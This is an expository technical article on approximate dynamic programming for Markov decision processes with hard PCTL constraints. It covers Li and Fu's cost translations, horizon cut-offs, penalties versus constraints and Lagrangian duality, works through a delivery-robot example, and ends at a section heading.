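# Approximate dynamic programming for Markov decision processes with soft objectives and hard probabilistic temporal-logic constraints

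## The planning problem and the terms it needs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices with partly random results. The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible, but many applications add a requirement that no amount of reward can override. For example, a robot should deliver parcels quickly, but the probability that it ever crashes must stay below a fixed limit. The reward is a soft objective, which the agent tries to maximize without having to reach a set level. The limit on the crash probability is a hard constraint, which every acceptable plan must meet. Probabilistic temporal logics can express such constraints exactly, including constraints on the order and timing of events.

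Dynamic programming solves an MDP by computing one number for each state. Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) describes those numbers with a much smaller set of parameters, so it can handle models with too many states to list. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Probabilistic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Li and Fu, 2018) applies ADP to maximising reward under a temporal-logic constraint. *Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Systems under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Li, 2022) restates and extends the method.

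### A robot with one choice

A delivery robot stands at a depot and makes a single choice among three actions.

| Choice | Reward | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| short | 10 | 0.2 |
| long | 6 | 0.02 |
| wait | 0 | 0 |

The robot's crash probability must be at most 0.05. Its reward depends only on the action it chooses, even if the run ends in a crash, so crashes matter only through the constraint. The robot may also choose among the three actions at random, with any probabilities.

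### States, policies and values

In Li and Fu's notation, an MDP has six parts. The agent moves among finitely many states, which form the set $S$, and its possible actions form another finite set, $A$. $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The distribution $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Each state is labeled with the basic facts that hold in it, such as "crashed" or "at the goal".

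A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action. It is memoryless if these probabilities depend only on the current state; in general, they may depend on the whole history. The probability of a crash depends on the agent's actions, so it is defined only once a policy is fixed. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, written $M^\pi$. For a memoryless policy, the chain moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)P(s' \mid s,a)$.

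The value function is the expected total reward from a state onward. For a starting state drawn from $\mu$ it is

$$V^\pi(\mu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value. Probabilities in the constraint are not discounted, so a crash at step 100 counts as much as a crash at step 1.

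Without a constraint, the best achievable values $V^*$ satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} V^*(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) \Big\}.$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Value iteration starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies this formula to every state. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to $V^*$. Taking a maximising action in each state then gives an optimal memoryless policy.

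A constraint upsets this procedure. The maximum in the Bellman equation compares actions one state at a time and by reward alone, whereas the probability of a crash depends on the policy as a whole. The problem that Li and Fu set out to solve is

$$\max_\pi V^\pi(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad M^\pi \models \phi,$$

where $\phi$ is a formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) and the symbol $\models$ stands for "satisfies". A policy that meets the constraint is feasible. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses the word in the same way: the initial state must satisfy the formula in the chain that the policy produces.

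Li's thesis requires the random initial state to satisfy $\phi$ with probability one, so the limit that $\phi$ places on the crash probability applies to each possible starting state separately. Suppose a robot starts in one of two places with equal probability, and its crash probability is 0.08 from the first and 0.01 from the second. If the limit is 0.05, the policy violates the constraint because the first starting state does not satisfy $\phi$, even though the average crash probability is 0.045.

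### Reading a PCTL formula

PCTL has two kinds of formula. Path formulas describe a single run of the system, and state formulas are true or false in a state. The probability operator makes a state formula from a path formula by bounding the probability that a run from that state satisfies the path formula. In the table, $\phi$ stands for a state formula, $\psi$ for a path formula, and $\bowtie$ for any of $\le$, $<$, $\ge$ and $>$.

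| Notation | Name | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{X}\,\phi$ | next | $\phi$ holds in the next state |
| $\phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\phi_2$ | until | $\phi_2$ holds at some point, and $\phi_1$ holds in every state before it |
| $\phi_1\,\mathsf{U}^{\le k}\,\phi_2$ | bounded until | the same, with $\phi_2$ reached within $k$ steps |
| $\mathsf{F}\,\phi$ | eventually | $\phi$ holds at some point |
| $\mathsf{G}\,\phi$ | always | $\phi$ holds in every state of the run |
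| $P_{\bowtie p}[\psi]$ | probability | a run from this state has property $\psi$ with probability $\bowtie p$ |
| $C_{\bowtie m}[\mathsf{F}^{\le k}\phi]$ | cost | the expected cost of reaching $\phi$ within $k$ steps is $\bowtie m$ |

"Eventually" is shorthand for an until formula whose first part is simply "true". "Always" can be defined using "eventually", since a run either stays free of crashes forever or crashes at some point. The robot's requirement therefore has two equivalent forms, $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{crash}]$ and $P_{\le 0.05}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{crash}]$, where $\neg$ means "not".

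Li and Fu take the cost operator, an addition to the original logic, from *Stochastic Model Checking* (2007), a tutorial by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker on verifying random systems. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) calls the logic PCTL without such an operator and PRCTL with one. Li and Fu also put the cost operator inside a probability operator. Their example $P_{>0.9}(\mathsf{X}\,C_{\le 100}[\mathsf{F}^{\le 5}\alpha])$ requires that, with probability above 0.9, the system reaches a state with property $\alpha$ within five steps, counted from the next step, at a total cost of at most 100. The bound of 100 here applies to the cost of an individual run, not to an average.

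The choice of operator can reverse the ranking of two policies. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a system that takes one preparatory step and then attempts a task by a safe or a risky procedure. The safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start. The risky one succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends in failure, from which the system can only reset. The probability of "success within two steps" is 0.5 with the risky procedure and 0.3 with the safe one. The probability of "no failure until success" is 1 if the system always uses the safe procedure, because it can keep trying, and 0.5 if it always uses the risky one.

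The planning problem becomes infeasible if we require both $P_{\ge 0.4}[\mathsf{F}^{\le 2}\,\text{success}]$ and $P_{\ge 0.9}[\neg\text{failure}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{success}]$. A policy can meet either requirement alone, but not both. Only the first attempt falls within two steps, so to meet the first requirement the system must use the risky procedure on that attempt with probability at least 0.5. The probability of failure is then at least 0.25, and the second requirement allows at most 0.1.

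Here, a single policy must satisfy the whole formula. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, point out that work on model checking (the automatic verification of a given model) often allows a different policy for each probability operator. Under that reading, the two requirements above would count as jointly satisfied, but this doesn't help an agent that has to act under one policy.

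### When a table of values is too large

Exact dynamic programming stores a value for every state, and each detail added to the model multiplies the number of states. A warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells has 10,000 positions. Adding eight headings and twenty battery levels gives 1.6 million states, and four actions per state give 6.4 million state–action pairs. Linear programming, another exact method, needs one unknown per state and one inequality per state–action pair. Li notes that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, but that size is still the obstacle. Tasks that require memory enlarge the state space further, because the state must also record progress through the task.

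ADP replaces the table with a formula. In the linear version that Li and Fu use,

$$V(s;\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_k(s)\,\theta_k,$$

the functions $\phi_k$ (not to be confused with logical formulas) are features that the designer picks in advance, such as closeness to a given landmark. The method has to find only the $K$ weights $\theta_k$. Their number does not depend on the number of states. Other forms of ADP approximate the policy, or both the policy and the value function; the last are known as actor–critic methods. Many ADP methods can also work from sampled runs in a simulator when nobody has written down the transition probabilities.

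Using a hundred weights reduces the number of unknowns to a hundred, but the 6.4 million inequalities remain unless the method samples from them. Two states with identical features also receive identical values, even if their true values differ. Such errors reduce reward, and in a constrained problem they can also make the policy unsafe, because the agent uses the approximate values to choose its actions, which affect its probability of crashing.

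### What "hard" means

Constraints that researchers call "hard" vary considerably in strictness, partly in how often a run may violate them. The strictest allow no violations, or none with positive probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a problem of this type, in which a run's accumulated safety cost must stay below a threshold with probability one. More permissive versions allow violations up to a stated probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, considers the requirement that a system remain in a safe set over the entire horizon with probability at least $1-\delta$.

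Both versions differ from an expected-cost constraint, which bounds only an average. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference with an agent that gains one unit of reward and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right and the episode ends. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average damage must not exceed 5, the best memoryless policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Damage then averages 5, but it exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and reaches 10 or more in roughly one in six. An expected-cost constraint is equivalent to a bound on the probability of an event, such as a crash, when the cost is 1 for runs in which the event occurs and 0 for all others.

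The difference also lies in when the constraint applies. It may bind only the agent's final policy, or it may bind throughout learning too. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies the second case in its strictest form, where the agent must satisfy the constraint almost surely even during training. The paper mentions planetary exploration and healthcare as settings where researchers have imposed a limit at every time step.

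The constraint in the PCTL problem above is "hard" because a policy with a crash probability of 0.06 is unacceptable under a limit of 0.05, however much reward it earns. This is a fairly mild sense of "hard", since the formula sets an allowed probability of failure and the constraint applies only to the final policy. A designer can write $P_{\ge 1}$ to rule out failures altogether, but the problem statement does not restrict the policies that an algorithm tries along the way. Li and Fu also describe their algorithm as converging "with probability one" to a policy that satisfies the constraints. That phrase refers to the success of the computation, and the resulting policy may still crash as often as the formula allows.

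### How the problem took shape

Li dates the MDP to work by Richard Bellman in 1957. Researchers later added bounds on expected costs, which gave the constrained MDP. Separately, around 1990, computer scientists developed PCTL to verify systems with random behaviour. Morteza Lahijanian and colleagues brought it into robot control, first in 2010 with formulas that contain a single "until". *Control of Markov Decision Processes from PCTL specifications* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2011) adapted model-checking algorithms to formulas with nested probability operators. *Temporal Logic Motion Planning and Control With Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta, 2012) added expected costs and Boolean combinations, and tested the approach on a small wheeled robot in a reconfigurable set of corridors. Their main aim was to maximise the probability of satisfying the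 formula, but a delivery robot with only that aim would simply wait. In 2015 Wang and colleagues applied an actor–critic form of ADP to the same aim. In 2018 Li and Fu made the formula a constraint, maximised reward instead, and used ADP to search for a policy. Work on the underlying logic problem continues. In 2025 Ohlmann and colleagues developed a value-iteration method for a new class of PCTL safety formulas. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) treats systems with unknown dynamics by computing lower and upper bounds on the probability that a formula's path property holds.

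## Turning temporal-logic formulas into cost constraints

Dynamic programming works with sums. It assigns a number to each step and computes the expected total. A PCTL formula doesn't have this form, so Li and Fu first translate it. They give each state–action pair a cost $d(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and add the costs along a run $\rho = s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots$ up to a stopping time $T$:

$$D_T(\rho)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d(s_t,a_t).$$

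With a suitable $d$, a bound on this undiscounted total can replace the formula.

The translation covers bounds on a probability, bounds on an expected cost, and "risk-sensitive" formulas, which bound the probability of reaching a target within a budget. State conditions must be simple combinations of labels, such as "at the goal and not crashed", so formulas cannot nest probability operators, which Ohlmann and colleagues allow in their safety formulas.

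### Probabilities as expected costs

For a formula $P_{\bowtie p}[\mathsf{F}\,\phi]$, Li and Fu make every state that satisfies $\phi$ absorbing, so a run that enters one stays there forever. The cost of an action is the probability that it leads straight into the target:

$$d(s,a)=\begin{cases}\sum_{s'\models\phi}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } s\not\models\phi,\\ 0 & \text{if } s\models\phi.\end{cases}$$

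The expected total over $T$ steps is then the probability of reaching the target within $T$ steps. Suppose each step reaches the target with probability 0.1. The first step contributes 0.1, and the second contributes 0.09 because the run is still outside the target with probability 0.9. The third contributes 0.081, so the probability of arriving within three steps is the sum, 0.271. With no limit on the number of steps, the formula becomes $\mathbb{E}[D_\infty]\bowtie p$, which is an expected-cost constraint. For the delivery robot, with "crashed" as the target, the expected cost is 0.2 for the short route, 0.02 for the long one and 0 for waiting, and it may not exceed 0.05.

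The absorbing states ensure that a run incurs the cost of entering the target at most once. Other translations count the time a run spends in unsafe states, which loses the exact match. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) bounds the average, over time steps, of the probability of being safe, which is necessary but not sufficient for staying safe throughout. A robot that spends one random step of every 100-step run in a forbidden zone is safe 99% of the time, yet every run violates the requirement.

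A stricter bound avoids this problem but rejects some acceptable policies. For runs with time steps $0$ to $T$, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* assigns a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one. If the expected total cost is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\delta$, so the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. Because this test counts every unsafe step, a robot that enters the zone with probability 0.02 and stays for ten steps has an expected count of 0.2. It fails the test for $\delta = 0.05$ even though its probability of a violation is only 0.02. Li and Fu count only the first entry, so the expected count equals the probability of a violation.

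Discounting would also break the equality. In the example with probability 0.1 per step, a discount factor of 0.9 would reduce the expected total to about 0.53, although the run is certain to reach the target eventually.

Under the lemma, a run that starts inside the target has a cost of 0 even though it satisfies "eventually $\phi$" immediately, so such starting states need a separate check. The absorbing states are meant only for calculating the constraint, and rewards should be calculated from the original model. For example, a robot that must reach a charger with probability 0.9 may go on to earn rewards after reaching it.

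The until formula $\neg\phi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\phi_2$ means "reach $\phi_2$ without passing through $\phi_1$ first". It uses the same cost, with $\phi_2$ as the target, but states that satisfy $\phi_1$ also become absorbing. If each step reaches the goal with probability 0.06 and a crash with probability 0.04, the costs add up to 0.6 in the long run. The remaining 0.4 is the probability of crashing first, after which the run stays in the crashed state and incurs no further cost.

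*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) lists several other ways to encode such probabilities from earlier work, including a maximum over time for reaching a target, a product over time for staying safe, and a sum of products for doing both. In the sum of products, the term for each time step is 1 if the run is in the target at that step and was in the safe set but outside the target at every earlier step. Li and Fu's absorbing states replace these products, leaving a plain sum.

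The lemma for "next" formulas appears to contain a counting error. For $P_{\bowtie p}[\mathsf{X}\,\phi]$, the cost is the probability that the next state satisfies $\phi$, whether or not the current one does, and no states become absorbing. Only the first step matters, so the stopping time should be $T=1$, but Li and Fu give $T=2$, and Li keeps it in the thesis. Their sum runs from $t=0$ to $T-1$, so $T=2$ adds the probabilities for the next two steps. If a policy has a probability of 0.04 at each step, the total is 0.08, and the policy fails a limit of 0.05 even though it meets the original constraint. With a lower bound, the error can accept a policy that violates the constraint. If $\phi$ is sure to be false at the next step and true at the one after, the total is 1, so the policy passes a test for $P_{\ge 0.9}[\mathsf{X}\,\phi]$ although the true probability is 0. The value 2 would be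 correct if $T$ counted the states on the path instead of the terms in the sum.

### The expected cost of reaching a target

For the cost formula $C_{\bowtie m}[\mathsf{F}^{\le k}\phi]$, the designer supplies real costs $c(s,a)$, such as energy or time. Li and Fu's 2018 lemma reuses the cost function of the probability formulas, which registers arrivals and ignores the energy. Li corrects this in the thesis by setting $d(s,a)=c(s,a)$ outside the target and $d(s,a)=0$ inside it, with the target states absorbing. The run stops at time $T$, which is either $k$ or the moment of arrival, whichever comes first. Its cost is

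$$X(\rho)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}d(s_t,a_t)+c_{\text{miss}}\,\mathbf{1}(s_T\not\models\phi),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is a large penalty for missing the deadline. The constraint is $\mathbb{E}[X]\bowtie m$, again an expected-cost constraint.

This equation combines the cost function from the thesis with the penalty test from the 2018 paper. The thesis tests $s_{T-1}$ instead of $s_T$. A run that reaches the target at time $T$ is still outside it at time $T-1$, so the thesis's test would penalise successful runs too.

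The penalty replaces a stricter convention, used in the tutorial by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, that assigns infinite cost to a run that fails to reach the target. *Reward-based properties*, a manual page for the widely used model checker PRISM, gives a similar rule for targets without a deadline, under which the expected cost is infinite if the probability of reaching the target is below 1. The stated reason is that a run that never reaches the target would usually keep accumulating cost forever, as when the cost is time.

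Li and Fu choose a finite penalty to keep the planning problem well defined, but its size affects which policies meet the cost limit. In the earlier example, the run reaches its target with probability 0.1 at each step, each step costs 1, the deadline is 44 steps and the limit on the expected cost is 15. The expected cost without the penalty is about 9.9, and the run misses the deadline with probability 0.0097. The policy passes with a penalty of 100, which raises the expected cost to 10.9, but fails with a penalty of 1,000, which raises it to 19.6. Under the original convention, it would fail for every finite limit.

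Choosing the penalty in effect also sets a tolerated probability of failure. If costs are never negative, a policy that keeps its expected cost at or below $m$ misses the deadline with probability at most $m/c_{\text{miss}}$, which is 1.5% for a limit of 15 and a penalty of 1,000. If the constraint is a lower limit on expected cost, the penalty helps satisfy it, so a policy can pass by missing the target. The same can happen under the infinite-cost convention.

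### Staying within a budget with a given probability

A risk-sensitive formula has the form

$$\phi_1\Rightarrow P_{\ge p}\big(\mathsf{X}\,C_{\le m}[\mathsf{F}^{\le k}\phi_2]\big).$$

For example, whenever a robot is at the loading bay, it must have a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching the charger within 20 steps on at most 100 units of energy, counting from the next step. The cost function is the one Li corrected, with $\phi_2$ as the target and its states absorbing. The run stops at time $k+1$ or on arrival, whichever comes first, and the constraint is

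$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}d(s_t,a_t)+c_{\text{miss}}\,\mathbf{1}(s_T\not\models\phi_2)\le m\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big)\ge p \quad\text{for every } s\models\phi_1.$$

The sum starts at $t=1$, as in the 2018 paper, because the formula counts from the next step. The thesis starts it at $t=0$ and so includes the cost of the first action. Any penalty above $m$ puts a failed run over budget, so the size of the penalty matters much less here than in an expected cost.

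Applying the constraint in every state that satisfies $\phi_1$ is stricter than Li's problem statement, which evaluates the formula only in the initial state. Under that statement, a robot that starts away from the loading bay would satisfy the implication trivially, whatever it did when it later reached the bay. The lemma's constraint prevents this, but it also restricts the policy in loading-bay states that the robot never visits.

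This is a chance constraint, and a bound on the average cost cannot replace it. Suppose one route to the charger uses 40 units of energy with probability 0.85 and 120 with probability 0.15. Its average is 52, but it stays within the budget of 100 only 85% of the time, which is not often enough. Another route uses 95 units with probability 0.95 and 600 with probability 0.05, so it meets the requirement even though its average is about 120.

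Any bound on a probability can be written as a bound on the expected value of an indicator, but this is an expected-cost constraint only if the indicator splits into a sum of costs that each depend only on the current state and action. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rewrites chance constraints using an indicator that equals 1 if the cost of the whole path reaches a threshold. That indicator doesn't split, because whether another 10 units of cost reach the threshold depends on how much cost the robot has already accumulated. The indicator of a crash does split, because a cost of 1 can be assigned to the step that enters the crashed state. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* attributes the popularity of expected-cost constraints partly to this additive structure, which they share with the value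 function for reward.

A planner can restore the additive structure by recording past spending in the state. Going over budget then becomes an event like a crash, but the model grows. With whole-number costs and a budget of 100, each state needs 101 versions, so the warehouse model with 1.6 million states would grow to about 160 million. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) notes that linear programming minimises an expected total cost in polynomial time, whereas the general upper bound for deciding whether a policy can keep to a budget with a given probability is exponential time.

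*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) adds that the set of feasible policies is generally nonconvex and that small errors in the model can change which policies are feasible. For example, if the model predicts that a route always costs exactly 100, the route appears to meet a budget of 100 in every run. If the route actually costs 101, it exceeds the budget in every run, even though the model's estimate of the average cost is off by only about 1%.

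### One symbol for two kinds of constraint

Li and Fu conclude that every formula in their three classes can take the form

$$\Pr\big(D(s,k;\pi)\ge\alpha\big)\le\beta .$$

The symbol $D$ sometimes means the cost of a single run and sometimes the expected cost. The thesis explicitly defines $D(s,k;\pi)$ as an expectation. Under that definition, it is a fixed number for a given state and policy, so the probability that it reaches $\alpha$ is either 0 or 1, and every $\beta$ below 1 gives the same constraint. The risk-sensitive formula would then only bound the expected cost. The robot would have to reject the route that stays within its energy budget 95% of the time and could accept the one that does so only 85% of the time.

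Reading $D$ as the cost of a single run distorts the probability formulas instead. Li and Fu remark that $D<\alpha$ is a special case of a chance constraint, $\Pr(D\ge\alpha)\le 0$. This is correct if $D$ is an expected cost. But if $D$ is the cost of one run and a crash costs 1, setting $\alpha=0.05$ rules out any chance of a crash, so the delivery robot could only wait.

A probability formula can be written as a chance constraint, $\Pr(D\ge 1)\le p$, if a run incurs a cost of 1 when it enters the target. Li and Fu's cost function doesn't work in this constraint because it averages over the possible next states. The short route would incur a cost of 0.2 whether or not the robot crashed, so no run would reach a cost of 1, and the robot could always take the short route despite its crash probability of 0.2. Averaging is harmless only if the constraint takes an expectation. The probability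 formulas and the expected-cost formulas should therefore become bounds on $\mathbb{E}[D]$, and only the risk-sensitive formulas need a bound on $\Pr(D\ge\alpha)$.

### Cutting off an infinite horizon

"Eventually" and "until" have no deadline, but a simulated run has to end. Li and Fu choose the cut-off with the $\epsilon$-return mixing time, the smallest $T$ for which running longer changes the expected total cost by at most $\epsilon$. If a run reaches its target with probability 0.1 at each step, it arrives within $T$ steps with probability $1-0.9^T$. Running longer can raise that probability by at most $0.9^T$, which is 0.0108 after 43 steps and 0.0097 after 44, so the mixing time for $\epsilon=0.01$ is 44 steps.

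Cutting a run short can only miss arrivals, so the error always has the same sign:

$$\mathbb{E}[D_T]\;\le\;\Pr(\mathsf{F}\,\phi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[D_T]+\epsilon .$$

A lower bound on the probability needs no adjustment, because a run that reaches its target within $T$ steps with probability at least $p$ also reaches it eventually with at least that probability. An upper bound has to allow for runs that reach the target after step $T$, so the test becomes $\mathbb{E}[D_T]\le p-\epsilon$. With a crash limit of 0.05 and $\epsilon=0.01$, the probability of a crash within $T$ steps may be at most 0.04.

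Passing either test guarantees that a policy satisfies the formula, but both tests can reject policies that satisfy it. In the 44-step example, the target is certain to be reached, but a test for $P_{\ge 0.995}[\mathsf{F}\,\phi]$ fails because the probability at the cut-off is only 0.990. When $p$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, no policy can meet the tightened upper bound, not even one that never crashes, because that would require a negative probability. The test therefore cannot handle a rule such as "never crash, with certainty". Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a better method for such cases, which searches the graph of possible transitions to find the states with probability exactly 0 or 1. This search does not require the transition probabilities, only which transitions are possible.

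Li and Fu misstate what $\epsilon$ bounds in their proof, although the inequality they use is correct. They write that a run that has not reached the target by the mixing time will reach it later with probability below $\epsilon$. In the example, a run still outside the target after 44 steps is certain to reach it eventually. The joint probability that a run misses the target for 44 steps and then reaches it is below 0.01.

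A small change from one step to the next also doesn't prove that the cut-off is late enough. In the same example, the 23rd step adds less than 0.01, but nearly 0.1 of the probability remains to be added after 22 steps. Forejt and colleagues give the same warning about value iteration for reachability probabilities. In one of their examples, the computation stops once no value changes by more than 0.001, and the result is still off by 0.0015.

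#### The horizon depends on the policy

The mixing time depends on the policy, which changes as the planner searches, so a cut-off that suits the current policy may be far too short for the next. Suppose the planner keeps the 44-step horizon and considers a policy that crashes with probability 0.0005 at every step. Its crash probability within 44 steps is about 0.022, which is below the tightened limit of 0.04, but it is certain to crash eventually. The correct horizon for this policy would be about 9,200 steps.

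Optimisation can make this worse, because a planner with a fixed horizon can satisfy the constraint by postponing crashes until after the cut-off, and it will favour such policies if they earn more reward. Li and Fu avoid the problem in their theory by assuming that sampled runs are at least as long as the current policy's mixing time. In practice, this would require a new mixing-time bound whenever the policy changes, or one horizon long enough for every policy the algorithm might try. Estimating the probabilities from a finite number of runs adds a separate error.

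#### Ergodic policies and absorbing states

The definition also assumes an ergodic policy. In many textbooks, "ergodic" means that the chain keeps returning to every state, which is impossible if a run can enter an absorbing state from another state. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, use the term more loosely for a chain with a well-defined stationary distribution, meaning long-run proportions of time spent in each state. They mostly assume that these proportions do not depend on the starting state. A chain in which every run eventually reaches a single absorbing target fits this usage, and their illustration of the $\epsilon$-return mixing time has an absorbing state.

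Under an until formula, a run can usually end either in the goal or in the states to avoid. The long-run behaviour then depends on the starting state and on chance, so even the looser assumption fails. Kearns and Singh also define their mixing time for the average payoff per step, whereas Li and Fu apply it to a total. In a chain that keeps returning to every state, a total of nonnegative costs is either always zero or grows without bound. The total stays finite here because of the absorbing states, which conflict with the ergodicity assumption.

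Li acknowledges in a remark in the thesis that, without ergodicity, it is unclear whether the chance constraints still represent the PCTL constraints. The remark mentions time-bounded operators, but these already have a finite horizon, so the doubt makes more sense for "eventually" and "until".

For those formulas, the truncation is sound even without ergodicity. The probability of having reached the target never decreases with time and is at most 1, so it converges under any policy. In the example with a 0.06 chance of the goal and a 0.04 chance of a crash at each step, the probability of reaching the goal later than step $T$ is $0.6\times0.9^T$, which falls below 0.01 at $T=39$.

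Li and Fu's suggested method for finding the horizon fails when the chain has two absorbing states. It bounds the mixing time using the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, which indicates how fast the chain settles. With two absorbing states, that eigenvalue is 1, the same as the largest, so the bound is infinite. A planner can instead use only the part of the matrix that covers states outside the target from which the run can still reach it. In this example, that part has a single eigenvalue, 0.9, which gives the correct rate.

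#### Avoiding the mixing time

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead puts a deadline into the requirement by interpreting every path formula over episodes of a fixed length $n$. This removes both $\epsilon$ and the question of ergodicity, but "never crash" then means only "do not crash within $n$ steps". If the robot stops after $n$ steps, the two requirements are equivalent. Otherwise, the policy that is certain to crash eventually would pass again if the episodes were short enough.

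If the model is known and small enough, the planner does not need to cut off the horizon. For a fixed memoryless policy, a system of linear equations gives the exact probability of ever reaching the target. Forejt and colleagues also give linear programs for the exact smallest and largest probabilities that any policy can achieve, but these programs become too large for many of the models that verification researchers use.

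## What the constraint costs in reward when the problem is solved exactly

A planner that solves a known model exactly has no approximation error, so any reward it loses is due to the constraint. The delivery robot's problem can be solved by hand. If the robot takes the short route with probability $q$ and the long route otherwise, it crashes with probability $0.2q+0.02(1-q)$, which reaches the limit of 0.05 at $q=1/6$. Its expected reward is then $10\cdot\tfrac16+6\cdot\tfrac56\approx 6.67$. If it waited instead of taking the long route, it could take the short route with probability $1/4$, but its expected reward would be only 2.5.

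Without the constraint, the robot would always take the short route and earn 10, so the constraint reduces its reward by 3.33. Banning random choices would reduce it by another 0.67, because the best single action within the limit is the long route, which earns 6.

### Why a penalty is not a constraint

A designer could replace the limit with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for crashing. The short route would then be worth $10-0.2\lambda$ on average, the long route $6-0.02\lambda$, and waiting 0. The best action depends on $\lambda$ as follows.

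| Penalty for a crash | Best action | Crash probability | Reward before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 22.2 | short | 0.2 | 10 |
| 22.2 to 300 | long | 0.02 | 6 |
| above 300 | wait | 0 | 0 |

No penalty makes the optimal mixture, which earns 6.67, the only best policy. At a penalty of $4/0.18 \approx 22.2$, the short route, the long route and every mixture of them are equally good. The best policies then include always taking the short route, which crashes four times as often as the limit allows.

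Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the level that a constraint would set. With a penalty of 30, the robot takes the long route. If the rewards for both routes later double, the long route is better only if the penalty exceeds 44.4, so a robot with the original penalty switches to the short route and its crash probability rises to 0.2. Doubling the rewards does not change the optimal policy under the constraint.

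Finding a workable penalty coefficient usually takes trial and error, and a small change can have a large effect. In the simulated Ant-Circle task, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that a coefficient of 1 gave high-reward policies with massive constraint costs, while a coefficient of 5 gave policies that never learned to collect reward.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. Lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit on crash probability from 0.05 to 0.06 visibly changes the specification. They direct this criticism at penalties for non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit soft preferences better.

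### The multiplier as the slope of a frontier

The reward–safety frontier gives the highest achievable reward for each limit on the crash probability. For the delivery robot, it has three straight segments. The reward rises from 0 to 6 as the limit goes from 0 to 0.02, then from 6 to 10 as the limit goes from 0.02 to 0.2, and stays at 10 after that. The slopes are 300, 22.2 and 0, so the thresholds in the penalty table are the slopes of the frontier.

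At a limit of 0.05, the multiplier is 22.2, which is the slope of the reward with respect to the limit at that point. Tightening the limit to 0.04 would reduce the reward by about 0.22. Tightening it from 0.02 to 0.01 would reduce the reward by 3, because the robot would have to start waiting on half of its trips.

The multiplier comes from the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

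$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V^\pi-\lambda\big(\Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{crash})-0.05\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a feasible policy, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least the policy's reward. The maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. A multiplier of 10 gives a bound of 8.5, and a multiplier of 100 gives 9. The lowest bound, 6.67, occurs at a multiplier of 22.2 and equals the best feasible reward. This equality is called strong duality, and when the two values differ, the difference is called the duality gap.

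Strong duality holds because the frontier is concave. The robot can achieve any point on the line segment between two policies' results by choosing between the policies at random, so the frontier never dips below that segment. Some straight line therefore touches the frontier at the chosen limit and never goes below it, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends this argument to MDPs with many steps. Its proof describes a policy by its occupation measure, which is how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Averaging two policies' occupation measures gives the occupation measure of a third policy, whose reward and constraint value are the averages of theirs. The frontier is therefore concave, even though reward is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. The proof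 also needs Slater's condition, which requires a policy that satisfies the constraint by some margin.

#### Deterministic policies

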